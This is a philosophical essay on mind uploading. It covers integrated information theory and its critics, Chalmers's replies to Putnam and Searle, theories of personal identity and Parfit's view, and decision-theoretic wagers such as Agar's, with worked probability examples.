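Many critics think integrated information theory attributes consciousness to the wrong systems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, argues that integrated information should be large only in systems that seem conscious. He describes networks of simple gates that do nothing intelligent but are so interconnected that, by the theory's measure, they could be more conscious than people. Tononi replied that even a plain grid of gates could be conscious. A theory can be right where common sense is wrong, but we would need strong independent evidence to accept that such a grid is conscious. Aaronson was criticising an earlier version of the measure. Mayner (2023), in *Integrated Information Theory*, says the latest version has a unique measure of information derived from the theory's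 own principles, though this does not by itself solve the grid problem.

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised another objection, arguing that theories of this kind are either false or untestable because a network with feedback can be *unfolded* into one without it. An engineer could unfold the three-gate network by building a new set of three gates for each tick, with each set feeding only the next. A run of a thousand ticks would take three thousand gates. The outputs would be the same, but the unfolded circuit would have no integrated information, because its later gates never affect its earlier ones. In principle, an unfolded copy of a person would give the same reports in every experiment, yet the theory implies that it would feel nothing.

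*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes the reply that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, which gives researchers a reason to trust them that does not apply to an unfolded copy. Researchers can then test a theory on people and apply it to machines. This is a reasonable way to choose between theories that make different predictions about people. But two theories could agree about every living brain and disagree about every computer, and experiments on people would not help an upload choose between them.

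*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 paper, criticizes integrated information theory's rejection of functionalism using versions of the gradual neuron replacement thought experiment. The theory makes the problem raised by gradual replacement sharper. Suppose engineers merge Robot's chips into one processor, a few at a time, and the whole system starts with a φ of 10 while one part of it has a φ of 8. When a merger lowers the whole system's φ to 7, the whole abruptly stops being a complex and the part becomes one. That small merger would replace a large conscious system with a smaller one without changing anything Robot says. Chalmers considers such jumps implausible, but as with Joe, unchanged reports cannot show whether one has happened.

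The theory also seems to imply that consciousness contributes nothing to behaviour, since an unconscious computer could do everything a person does, including write poems about the smell of coffee. It would then be hard to explain why consciousness evolved, or why what we say about it should be true.

The first part of this charge is mistaken. The theory identifies a person's consciousness with causal powers in her brain, and these help produce what she does, even if a computer could produce the same behaviour in another way. Similarly, the wind moves a sailing boat even though a motor boat can reach the same harbour without it. Evolution may also have favoured integrated brains because they do a lot with few parts. In 2014 Larissa Albantakis and colleagues let simulated creatures evolve, and those in more demanding environments tended to develop more integrated wiring.

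The worry about what we say is harder to answer. The computer describes the smell of coffee exactly as the woman does, because both carry out the computations that produce the description. Defenders of the theory have to explain why her words should match the causal structure of her brain, when a machine with a quite different structure can produce the same words. The robot's assurances would therefore be worthless to someone considering an upload, even if the robot was sincere in the sense of having no program for lying.

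### Does a stone run the program?

Anyone who thinks the right program is enough needs to say what it takes for a physical object to run one. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had helped found functionalism, argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a simple kind. Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it had the right form.

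If the three gates start at 010, they go through 101, 111 and 110 to 100. A stone warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state each minute. If we label its state at noon "010", its state a minute later "101", and so on, then by 12:04 the stone has gone through the same sequence as the gates. With enough states and labels, it could go through the states of a human brain in the same way. If this counted as running the brain's program, and running the program were enough for consciousness, any stone would be as conscious as a robot running that program.

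Chalmers replies that a system must also have the right counterfactual relations, which describe what it would have done in other circumstances. At 12:02 the network is in state 111. If gate A had been off, the state would have been 011 and the next 101. No state of the stone has the label "011", because the labels cover only the states the stone was actually in.

Chalmers also requires the object's parts to match the program's parts. An object with a reliable clock and a dial with many settings could satisfy the counterfactual test for a program whose states have no parts. To run the three-gate program, the stone would need three separate parts, one for each gate, that would follow all eight lines of the table whatever state they started in. A stone is very unlikely to have such parts, but the processor has them, because cells a, b and c follow every line. Chalmers's conditions therefore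 exclude the stone and include the ordinary computer.

This convincingly answers Putnam and Searle by showing that running a program can be a fact about an object and not just a way of describing it. But it does not show that running the right program is enough for consciousness, because under integrated information theory the computer also differs from the stone, yet the emulation would not be conscious. Searle has made the same objection to that theory, saying that information exists only for an observer. *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (2020) reports Koch and Tononi's reply that integrated information consists of differences that matter to the system itself.

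### Intrinsic computational functionalism

Two recent papers try to keep computational functionalism while requiring the computation to belong to the system itself. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept that labels depend on an observer. Someone could read the changing voltage in a wire as Beethoven's Fifth or as a list of share prices. But whatever she calls it, the voltage still opens or closes the next transistor. They propose two conditions for any computation that could matter for consciousness:

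- Its description must not depend on an observer's labels, and it must stay the same if someone renames the variables.
- The system's parts must constrain one another, in a way that shows in how the system would respond if someone interfered with it.

They regard these conditions as necessary but not sufficient. Chalmers also requires the right causal pattern, but Ma and Kanai add that the system's own behaviour must determine the level at which we describe that pattern.

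Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, apply this idea to a network of two connected variables. They compare it with an unfolded circuit, a lookup table that stores the right output for every history of inputs, and a machine that keeps each variable in a register. All three can give the right outputs, at least for a run of limited length. But suppose someone holds one variable fixed in the original network. In the register machine, she can get the same effect by holding one register fixed. In the unfolded circuit, she would have to hold a different part fixed for each step, and the lookup table need not have any such part. So only the register machine matches the original network in the sense Kanai and Ma require.

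Kanai and Ma use the same approach to answer a puzzle by the philosopher Tim Maudlin. He imagined a machine, Olympia, that goes through one fixed sequence of movements, with spare machinery attached that would take over if the input were different. The spare machinery gives Olympia the right counterfactual relations, but it never moves, so it is hard to believe that unplugging it would end Olympia's experience. They count only the counterfactual relations that depend on parts active in the actual run, such as a register that the machine reads and writes at every step. This deals with Olympia, but it fits badly with integrated information theory's prediction that silent neurons contribute to experience.

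Kanai and Ma say that an ordinary computer may or may not pass. The processor with cells a, b and c shows why. If someone changes a cell only between complete cycles, the processor responds exactly as the gates would. If someone changes b in the middle of a cycle, the processor can reach a state that the gates would not. Whether the computer passes therefore depends on which kinds of interference count. Kanai and Ma want the system's own organisation to settle this, but they acknowledge that choosing the right level of description is still an open problem.

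They also question the verdict on the 117-unit computer. Integrated information theory allows consciousness at only one level of description in any place, the level with the most integrated information. If experience could exist at more than one level, an emulation might have it at the level of simulated neurons, whatever was true of the circuits underneath. Marshall and colleagues can reply that every experience is unified and has definite limits. But the fact that my experience has definite limits doesn't obviously rule out another experience on the same hardware.

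Kanai and Ma allow for small errors in a copy too. Let k be the difference in organisation between a brain and its upload, and q the difference between their experiences. If

q ≤ L × k

for some constant L, a small error in organisation can make only a limited difference to experience. Nobody knows the value of L, or whether there is one. If it were enormous, a barely detectable error in the emulation could still change how everything felt.

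Their main result is that if consciousness depends only on a system's own causal organisation, any system with the same organisation has the same consciousness. As they admit, this follows almost immediately from their definitions. Still, it means critics of uploading should have to say what structure a simulation lacks, instead of just repeating that it is a simulation. Integrated information theory does specify such a structure, whether or not the theory is true.

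### Choosing the robot's computer

Suppose engineers load the same emulation of a woman into two robots. One has an ordinary processor, and the other has a physical element for each of her neurons, connected as the neurons were. Both robots tell the same stories about her childhood. Views differ on which robot has the organisation that consciousness requires.

| View | Stone with clever labels | Robot with an ordinary processor | Robot with an element for each neuron |
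|---|---|---|---|
| Any labelling is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chalmers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intrinsic computational functionalism | No | Undecided | Yes, if the elements affect one another as neurons do |
| Integrated information theory | No | No | Possibly |

Both robots run the same software, so if only one is conscious, the hardware makes the difference. On integrated information theory, and perhaps on intrinsic computational functionalism, transferring the software is therefore not enough. The woman would also have to choose a robot whose computer had the right causal structure.

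She could not yet check this by calculating φ. The number of possible cuts grows so quickly with the number of units that nobody can do the full calculation for anything like a brain. Marshall and colleagues are working on approximations, but they point out that an ordinary computer is comparatively easy to analyse because it has bottlenecks. Neuromorphic hardware lacks them, so a robot that runs on it would be the hardest to check, even though it looks the most promising on their theory.

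## Whether the upload would be the same person

Even if the upload is conscious and the robot wakes with all of a woman's memories, it might still be someone else, like Chalmers's exact twin. Philosophers distinguish *qualitative identity*, which is exact similarity, from *numerical identity*, which is being one and the same thing. Two new coins from one mint may be exactly alike, but they are still two coins. Someone who hopes to live on in a robot usually wants numerical identity, because she wants to wake up there herself.

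### Two arguments with opposite conclusions

Chalmers gives one argument that a person would die in destructive uploading and another that the person would survive. In the pessimistic argument, technicians scan the brain of a man called Dave without harming it. BioDave, the original, gets up from the table, and DigiDave, the upload, wakes in the computer. It seems natural that BioDave should keep Dave's possessions and friends, and that DigiDave is only a copy.

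1. When the scan leaves the brain unharmed, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the brain either.
3. So when the scan destroys the brain, DigiDave is not Dave.

One way to reject premise 2 is a *closest-continuer theory*, on which a person survives as whichever later being continues him most closely. BioDave is the closest continuer if he exists; otherwise, DigiDave is. But then who DigiDave is depends on what happens to a brain that no longer affects him. If a technician forgot to destroy it, DigiDave would be a new person with false memories, although nothing inside him would be different.

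Rejecting premise 1 means holding that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, and if both are Dave, they are identical to each other. They can't be, since one may be asleep while the other is awake. Chalmers thinks an optimist does better to call this a case of *fission*, in which Dave divides into two people. On this view, neither is strictly identical to Dave, but he survives as both in whatever sense matters.

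In the optimistic argument, silicon circuits replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. Daveₙ is the system after n months, and Dave₀ is the original man.

1. For every n below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If every step preserves the person, Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

Premise 2 follows from the logic of identity. Anyone who rejects premise 1 has to say that one of the 1 per cent replacements ends Dave's life. Chalmers would then divide that replacement into smaller steps, until replacing a single neuron would have to end Dave's life. But neurons die in all of us, and no one thinks that this kills us.

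Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, argues that a self could survive many replacements and then suddenly vanish, just as water stays liquid as it cools and then freezes at a certain temperature. The comparison shows that a series of small steps can lead to a large change. But we can see ice and explain how it forms, whereas nobody has found any sign of a point at which someone who still thinks and talks as before stops being the same person.

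A pessimist could instead say that survival comes in degrees. If each month preserved 99 per cent of whatever survival consists in, about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰) would remain after 100 months, and Dave would have faded without dying at any particular moment. Chalmers objects that the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains might then be slowly killing us too. The pessimist can answer that silicon is a bigger change than fresh molecules, but needs to explain why the material matters to identity if it doesn't matter to consciousness.

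Chalmers strengthens the optimistic case by supposing that Dave stays awake throughout. Dave's consciousness then continues from moment to moment, forming a single stream, which Chalmers takes as a very strong reason to think there is a single person.

The two conclusions are compatible, since Dave might survive gradual replacement and die in a destructive scan. They conflict only if anyone who could survive gradual replacement could also survive instant replacement of the whole brain. Chalmers supports this premise by imagining the gradual process sped up from months to hours, minutes and seconds, and asking where the difference from instant replacement could lie. He thinks a pessimist should reply that the intermediate brains are needed to carry the person from the old brain to the new one.

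### Whether gradual replacement is safer than a scan

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that this reply fails. They assume that both procedures work perfectly, destroy the original brain and produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. They then connect the two through a third procedure, instantaneous replacement, in which tiny devices enter the brain, each learns the function of one neuron, and a master switch makes them all take over at once.

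According to Wiley and Koene, a destructive scan differs from instantaneous replacement only in distance. Even when the replacement devices are inside the skull, the centre of each is some 10 to 100 microns from the centre of its neuron, so the neuron's function always jumps a gap. If a person could survive a jump of microns but not of metres, there would have to be a cut-off, or a range of distances at which the result was, say, 70 per cent the old person and 30 per cent a new one. They find both ideas absurd. They add that the jumps across a whole brain total hundreds of kilometres or more, but this proves little, because each neuron's function still moves only microns.

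Instantaneous and slow replacement differ only in speed. To finish in 100 days, the devices would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second, and to finish in one day, a million. Wiley and Koene see no plausible speed at which the person would stop surviving. They conclude that slow replacement and a destructive scan should be judged the same way, and they favour the view that the person survives both.

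This looks like the old puzzle in which someone removes grains from a heap one at a time and concludes that a single grain is a heap. Wiley and Koene reply that everyone agrees a grain is not a heap, whereas the question here is whether the two ends of the series differ at all. Their reply is a good one to someone who distinguishes the two ends only on a hunch.

Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, offers a better reason. If mechanics replace a car's parts over many years, the owner still has the same car. If they scrap it and build the same model from new parts, she has a new one. Two things can therefore be exactly alike and still differ in whether they are the original, because they have different histories. Weber explains the difference by *immanent causation*, in which an object's own earlier state causes its later state. A new part that works alongside old ones eventually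 becomes an old part itself. In his toy model, an object has 100 parts and a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If r parts change in each unit of time, the share of old parts settles at

1 − 3r/100.

This gives 97 per cent when r is 1, 85 per cent when r is 5 and 70 per cent when r is 10. If every part changes at once, the share of old parts drops to zero. On this account, speed matters because it affects the extent to which the old object produces the new state.

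Weber shows that someone can consistently trust gradual replacement and distrust a scan, but it is less clear that the difference he identifies matters to a person. A perfect chip does its neuron's job from the first moment, so it is hard to see why it needs time to become part of the brain. The devices in Wiley and Koene's story also learn their jobs from living neurons, so the old brain shapes the new one even when the switch is instantaneous. Weber has to say this is the wrong kind of causation. He also assumes that a person cannot outlast her "mental hardware". Someone who thinks memory and character make the person will deny this. He admits that his view requires either a sharp cut-off speed or a range of speeds at which there is no fact about whether the person survives.

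*Uploads, Faxes, and You* (Goldwater 2021) denies that gradual replacement is uploading at all. Replacing a page's fibres one by one, however quickly, is not faxing it, because a fax machine scans a page so that another machine can print a copy. The dispute is partly about the word "uploading", but it also has a practical side. After a gradual replacement inside the skull, surgeons could physically move the woman's artificial brain to the robot, just as they could move a living brain. If engineers instead copied its program into the robot's computer, they would add a step that the argument about Dave₁₀₀ does not cover. They could avoid this step by moving each neuron's processing to the computer by radio, one neuron at a time, as in one version Chalmers describes.

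### Theories of personal identity

According to *psychological theories*, which go back to Locke, a later person is me if her memories, intentions and character depend on mine in the right way. This dependence can be indirect. An old general who has forgotten his boyhood can be the same person as the boy if he remembers being a young officer who remembered being the boy. Some theorists require the dependence to run through the same brain, but others accept any cause, including a scan.

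In *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, Olson raises a problem for those who think psychological continuity is enough for survival, whatever causes it. If a person can be uploaded to one computer, he can be uploaded to two, and one person cannot be two people. The usual solution is to add that a person survives only if there is no branching, meaning that only one later person is psychologically continuous with him. But then a harmless brain scan would be fatal if someone used it to make an upload, because two people would be psychologically continuous with the original and neither would be him. Olson says that, for all we know, Martians are scanning us now, and any of us might cease to exist without anybody noticing.

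Olson argues that we are material things, most likely organisms. A material thing can change all its parts over time but not all at once, so nobody can send a dog by telegraph. Scanning an organism may leave it unharmed or destroy it, but never turns it into information. On this view, none of us could become an upload.

On the *organism view*, a person is an animal, so even moving her original brain to a robot might not move her. The brain is only one of the animal's organs, and the animal may stay behind with an empty skull. Weber notes, however, that some defenders of the view think an organism goes where its brain goes, because the brain supports its characteristic capacities.

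The philosopher Jeff McMahan avoids this result with the *embodied mind account* he defends in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). On this account, a person survives as long as enough of her brain survives and can still produce consciousness. She therefore survives if her living brain moves to a robot, but a program made from a scan is someone else. This fits the common reaction to stories about brain transplants. Gradual replacement is harder to judge, because living brains also renew their matter bit by bit. Her survival then depends on whether an organ that has slowly turned to silicon is still the same brain, and Weber thinks it is.

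Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, compares a person to a word. If "the" occurs twenty times on a page, the page contains twenty *tokens* of one *type*, the English word "the". Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but the play survives as a type. Walker suggests that a destructive scan likewise destroys the token of a person and saves the type.

To show that the type is worth having, Walker imagines someone who is about to have a massive stroke. Aliens can make a molecular replica of her with healthy arteries, but only one of the two bodies may live. Walker says that most people he has asked would save the replica, since it keeps the memories and personality that the stroke would damage. But this choice may only show that people care about the future of their character and plans, which they could do even if the replica were someone other than themselves. Walker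 tries to rule this out by stipulating that the choice is selfish, but people may not be able to set aside their other concerns when asked.

Goldwater reaches the related conclusion that uploading can preserve a mind only if minds are abstract objects, like novels. Every copy of a novel contains the novel, whereas a copy of a painting is not the original. He takes no position on whether minds are abstract objects.

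If people are patterns, branching is no problem, because one person can have many instances. Olson objects that a pattern cannot think or fall asleep, because patterns never change. Goldwater replies that patterns can change, as a novel does when its author revises it, and that the physical instances could do whatever the person does. But suppose two robots run the same woman's upload and only one is in pain. The pain belongs to that instance, so someone who dreads pain seems to care about instances. Walker's theory fits this better, because it counts the loss of an instance as a real loss.

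The table shows where each theory leads if the upload is conscious.

| Theory | Living brain in a robot | Gradual replacement | Scan, original destroyed | Scan, original alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity, any cause, no branching | She survives | She survives | She survives | Neither person is her |
| Organism view | She survives only if the organism goes with its brain | The robot is not her | The robot is not her | Only the original is her |
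| Embodied mind | She survives | She survives if it is still the same brain | The robot is not her | Only the original is her |
| Closest continuer | She survives | She survives | She survives if the upload is close enough | Only the original is her |
| Type and token | The type survives, and the token does if her brain is enough | The type survives, and the token may | The type survives in a new token | Both are her type, but only the original is her token |
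| Abstract object | She survives | She survives | She survives | Both are instances of her |

A transfer that keeps the original brain does at least as well as a destructive scan at preserving the person on every theory of personal identity, except possibly the organism view. On that view, which holds that a person is a living organism, both may fail.

### Parfit on what matters

In *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022), Olson asks whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it could not move us to a computer. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters in survival, which gives a reason to think it might.

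His argument starts from the fact that people can live with one hemisphere of the brain. Suppose that each half of my brain could support my memories and character. If surgeons moved one half to a new body and the other half died, I would survive. Now suppose they move both halves, to two different bodies. The two resulting people are different people, so I can't be both, and there is no reason why I should be one rather than the other. So strictly I am neither. But my relation to the person with the left half is the same as it would have been if the right half had died. If that relation was good enough when only one half survived, it seems irrational to fear the double operation as I would fear death.

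Parfit called the important relation R. It consists of psychological connections, such as memory and intention, and overlapping chains of them. If PI stands for personal identity and U for uniqueness, meaning that R holds to only one future person, then on his view

PI = R + U.

Fission removes U and leaves R. Since U concerns only whether somebody else exists, Parfit concluded that losing it cannot matter much.

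However, living brain tissue survives in fission, as it does in the amputation argument's stories of lost limbs, because each of the two people has half of the original brain. Fission supports the claim that R matters when part of the brain carries it, and an upload has no such part. Parfit needs the further claim that any cause of R will do. He defends it by arguing that if artificial eyes let a blind person see as well as anyone, it hardly matters that the cause is unusual. But the person who gets artificial eyes is still there after the operation to enjoy the result. With an upload, we are asking whether the person who hoped to benefit is still there.

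McMahan accepts that identity is not what matters but rejects the claim that any cause of psychological continuity is enough. He thinks that rational concern for one's own future requires enough of one's brain to keep existing and working. On his view, I would have reason to care about both people after the fission, but not to care about an upload in the same way.

The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has proposed a procedure somewhere between fission and a scan. Surgeons would separate the brain's hemispheres and connect each one to an empty artificial hemisphere, as the Uehiro Oxford Institute's post *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* explains. If consciousness spread across each connection, engineers could later join the two artificial halves into one digital mind. The patient's body would eventually die. The post concludes that the human organism does not survive, but that on some philosophical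 views what matters does survive. Unlike an upload made from a scan of a dead brain, this one would have shared a stream of consciousness with the living brain. McMahan could still object that no part of the original brain remained at the end.

### The original alive and the original destroyed

Suppose a nondestructive scan copies a woman's mind to a robot. If any cause of R is enough, she and the robot both have what mattered to her before the scan. She then learns that her heart will fail within a week. Parfit discusses a similar case, in which a man on Earth is about to die while his replica lives on Mars, and holds that the man's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival.

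The robot remembers everything up to the scan but nothing the woman has done since. Parfit compares this kind of loss to taking a sleeping pill that erases the memory of one's last waking minutes. But the sleeper expects to wake up, whereas the woman expects a week of fear, which the robot will not remember, and then nothing. It is very hard to believe that she should worry no more than someone taking the pill. She could take comfort in the robot's future, as Chalmers said he might in his twin's, and still think she was going to die.

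If the scan destroys her brain instead, there is no week of waiting and no other candidate to be her. Relation R holds only between her and the robot, so on the broad psychological theory the robot is her. Parfit would add that once we know the robot has her memories and how it got them, there is no deeper fact to discover about whether she is in it. The question would be like asking whether a club that closed and reopened years later with the same rules is the same club or a new one.

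But the robot is the same in both cases. If the woman who lives for another week is right to feel that the robot's future is not hers, it isn't obvious why a faster death should make it hers. This restates the argument from nondestructive uploading in terms of what she has reason to care about. Parfit can accept the comparison and conclude instead that she should not fear her death so much even when she lives for another week.

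### Why many people still want identity

Hauskeller rejects the idea that a mind with the right contents must be the same self. In response to the comparison of a mind to a novel, he points out that a book needs a reader. Two people absorbed in the same page of *Ulysses* may have exactly the same thoughts, but they are still two people. Similarly, an upload might have all of a woman's memories and still be a different self. He also thinks that a person's identity does not depend on what anybody decides, whereas we can settle a ship's identity by deciding what to call it.

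The example of the readers is convincing because the two people exist at the same time. It is less helpful when one person exists before a scan and one after it, because the question is then whether they are the same person. Hauskeller also has no test for when one self has replaced another. He could reply that there is still a fact about whether this has happened, but then one self might also replace another during sleep without anyone knowing.

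Walker uses a similar possibility to argue against the view that survival requires keeping the same body. He imagines scientists discovering that aliens replace everyone's body with an exact copy each night. Most of us would go on using our driving licences and looking after our children, and would not conclude that we were born this morning. People probably would react that way, but the copies would do so whether or not the originals had died.

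Susan Schneider, who argues in *Future Minds* that personal identity is a serious problem for transhumanism, also objected to uploading in a 2012 paper with Joe Corabi. In a passage quoted by Wiley and Koene, they argue that the person would have to jump from brain to computer without passing through the places in between, which is an odd way for anything to move. Wiley and Koene answer that minds have no location and so never need to move. That answer suits someone who already thinks of a mind as a pattern. If a person is a concrete thing, like an animal or a brain, the objection is strong against a scan but weaker against gradual replacement. Chalmers replied to Corabi and Schneider that gradual replacement is a long series of small changes with no dramatic moment of transfer.

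Accepting Parfit's view may weaken a person's reason to upload. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that if people are only patterns, surviving as an upload may be possible, but transhumanists must explain why we should want it so much. If people are what we ordinarily take them to be, the wish makes sense, but transhumanists must explain how an upload could fulfil it. Parfit himself wrote that his view made him care less about the rest of his own life and more about the lives of others. Someone who came to agree with him might be content to let a robot carry on her work, but she might also be less afraid of dying without uploading.

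## What to choose when no argument is decisive

Neither side has an argument strong enough to rule out reasonable disagreement. Chalmers gives good reasons to think that a brain made of chips would be conscious, but a biological naturalist can reasonably reject them, and the dispute about personal identity is just as open. Anyone offered uploading will still have to decide, and delaying the decision amounts to declining.

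### Agar's wager

Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that it would be irrational to accept. He does not claim to show that uploading fails. His target is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects people to turn their brains into machines and become vastly more intelligent. Agar calls his argument Searle's Wager, after Pascal's argument that it is prudent to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist. It runs roughly as follows:

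1. If Searle is right that no program can think, destructive uploading is death.
2. Nobody can be certain that Searle is wrong.
3. By the time anyone can upload, people will probably have safer ways to live longer and improve their minds.
4. What uploading would add to those benefits is not worth the risk of death.
5. So it is irrational to upload.

Agar considers only two outcomes, one in which the upload is conscious and is you, and one in which it is not conscious. He leaves out a third, in which the robot is conscious but is somebody else. Adding it helps his case, because the original person would die in that outcome too.

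Premise 2 is hard to deny, and even Kurzweil accepts that objective measurement alone cannot settle questions about consciousness. Premise 3 is more doubtful. Agar relies on the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's idea of *longevity escape velocity*, the point at which new therapies add years to our lives faster than we use them up. Agar expects us to reach that point before we can upload minds, because he thinks uploading would require a complete understanding of the brain. But Sandberg and Bostrom argue that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought, so the order is less certain than Agar suggests.

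Agar supports premise 4 by comparing two lottery tickets. One gives a one-in-ten chance of $1 million and the other a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. Both are worth $100,000 on average, but most of us would prefer the first, because a million dollars already buys most of what we want. Agar thinks a long, healthy life with a somewhat better brain would also satisfy most of our desires, and few of us have desires that only a mind the size of a planet could satisfy. Such a mind might also stop caring about what we value now. A parent would find it as chilling to learn that she would soon stop caring about her children as to learn that she could no longer protect them.

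Agar applies the wager to gradual replacement too. He would accept chips in peripheral areas, such as those that process visual information, but not in the parts responsible for conscious thought. This compromise is still risky because seeing is a conscious experience. If Searle is right, someone with chips in her visual cortex might lose her sight without knowing it.

### Levy's objection and Agar's answer

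Agar wrote that the wager needs only a chance above zero that Searle is right. In *Searle's Wager*, Levy (2011) objects that a rule against any action that might cause death cannot guide anyone, because it covers too many actions, including crossing the road. A summary of the exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives an example that is more awkward for Agar. He approves of implants that improve particular mental abilities, but these rely on the brain working in fairly separate modules. If it doesn't, an implant, like uploading, might end consciousness.

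Pascal could ignore the size of the probability because the reward in his wager was infinite, but the reward for uploading is finite, so the size of the probability matters, as Agar also says later in his 2011 paper.

Levy also accuses Agar of switching between two points of view. In the version IEET gives, someone chooses between £1 million for certain and a 1 per cent chance of £150 million. Most people would take the million, but a multimillionaire might prefer the gamble because another million would change little for her. Agar judges the benefits of uploading as we would, with our short lives and ordinary brains, but he judges the risk as someone with centuries to lose would. That person might value a few more biological improvements as little as the multimillionaire values another million.

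Agar replied in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012). According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), he concedes that a risk merely above zero is not enough, but argues that the real risk is high enough to matter. He appeals to *epistemic modesty*, the principle that you should take seriously the possibility that people who disagree with you are right if they know the facts as well as you do and have no ulterior motive. Searle and his critics disagree in this way.

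To show what it means to take the possibility of error seriously, Agar imagines an omniscient being who offers to bet on your philosophical beliefs. You win a small sum if they are true and die if they are false. Agar is pretty sure that everything is physical, but he wouldn't bet his life on it. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that this only restates his wager about uploading and makes refusal too easy. Nobody should risk their life for a small sum, even at very good odds. Uploading, by contrast, might offer centuries of life.

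Agar answers the charge about points of view by questioning whether the future Kurzweil imagines is desirable. In that future, minds spread until they fill the universe, and Agar thinks individual people might disappear in the process. This is a good reason to be wary of Kurzweil's future, but not a reason to refuse uploading if the upload would live in one robot, think at normal speed and keep seeing her friends.

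Agar also allows an exception for a person dying of cancer. She has little to lose, so uploading could be rational for her.

### Putting numbers on the choice

Let c be a woman's credence, or degree of confidence, that the upload would be conscious, and i her credence that it would be her if it were conscious. If she thinks that what matters in survival is something other than identity, i can stand for her credence that the upload would preserve that instead. Her chance of surviving is then

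p = c × i.

To estimate c, she can divide her confidence among several theories. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) do something similar for AI systems in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*. They assess the evidence separately under 13 perspectives on consciousness, then average the results, giving more weight to those experts find more plausible. They urge caution about the resulting probabilities, and the same caution applies to the invented numbers here.

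Suppose she gives computational functionalism a weight of 50 per cent, views that require the right physical causal structure 20 per cent, and biological naturalism 30 per cent. If an upload on an ordinary computer has a 90 per cent chance of being conscious on the first view and 10 per cent on each of the others, then

c = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.5.

A robot with a physical element for each neuron might have an 80 per cent chance on the causal-structure views, which would raise c to 0.64. She chooses the ordinary computer and sets i at 0.6, which gives her a 30 per cent chance of surviving.

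Now let death be worth 0 to her and a successful life as an upload 100. These values should already allow for Agar's point that a life ten times as long may not be ten times as good. If declining is worth D, uploading is the better bet when

100 × c × i > D.

If she is healthy, D might be 60, and she would need a 60 per cent chance of survival to break even. Since i is 0.6, she would have to be completely certain that the upload would be conscious. If she has a few weeks to live, D might be 2, and she would need to be only about 3 per cent confident that the upload would be conscious.

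The formula also shows how much Agar's argument depends on premise 4. He says that a credence of 20 per cent or even less in Searle's view is enough to make uploading irrational. But a 20 per cent credence leaves an 80 per cent chance of survival, so uploading is the better bet if a successful upload's life would be worth more than 1.25 times the life she would give up. Agar therefore has to show that it would be worth less than that. This is plausible for someone who can already expect to live for centuries, but not for a healthy 70-year-old without de Grey's therapies.

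Some outcomes may be worse than death. In a LessWrong discussion of *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, the writer Gwern warned that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies for ages. If this outcome is a hundred times as bad as a successful upload's life is good, a 1 per cent chance of it cancels the expected benefit. Becoming more confident that uploads are conscious does not remove this worry, because only a conscious upload could suffer. Anyone who fears such abuse has reason to ask who would control the computer before asking what consciousness is.

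### When she can keep her brain

The wager changes if surgeons can put her living brain in a robot. Suppose her heart is failing but her brain is healthy, the operation has an 80 per cent chance of success, and life in the robot would be worth 70 to her. That life is worth less than an upload's because her brain will go on ageing. The operation is then worth 0.8 × 70 = 56, far more than the 2 she gets by declining everything.

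| Situation | Best alternative to uploading now | Break-even chance of survival | Break-even credence that the upload is conscious, if i is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Decline, worth 60 | 60% | 100% |
| Dying, with no way to keep her brain | Decline, worth 2 | 2% | 3% |
| Dying of heart failure, with a robot for her brain | Keep the brain, worth 56 | 56% | 93% |
| Dying of a brain disease, with a robot for her brain | Keep the brain, worth 4 | 4% | 7% |

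If the woman with the failing heart has a 30 per cent chance of surviving as an upload, she should keep her brain if the robot is available and upload if it is not. The difference between the two kinds of transfer matters most in practice here. Agar's exception for the dying covers only people whose brains cannot outlive their bodies.

Keeping the brain also leaves her free to upload later. Suppose that a later upload, if it succeeded, would add another 50 to what her life in the robot had already given her. Her whole plan is then worth

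0.8 × (70 + 50p) = 56 + 40p.

Uploading now is worth 100p, so it is better only if p is above 93 per cent. While she waits, she may also learn something that changes her estimate of p.

Nobody can justify giving the operation an 80 per cent chance of success today. The pump in Dallas supplied pigs' brains for only five hours, and the animals never woke up. If the chance of success were below about 43 per cent, uploading immediately would be better than the operation alone, even with p at 30 per cent.

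The last row of the table is for someone with a disease such as Alzheimer's, which would remain if her original brain were moved into the robot. That makes uploading look better, but the disease is also destroying the memories that a scan would have to copy. The earlier she uploads, the more of her the scan captures, but the more years of good life she risks losing.

### What philosophers and neuroscientists think

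A person who can't judge the arguments might ask what experts believe. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey that asked whether someone survives when a digital emulation replaces her brain. Of about a thousand philosophers who answered this question, 27.5 per cent accepted or leaned towards survival, 54.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards death, and 18.4 per cent gave some other answer.

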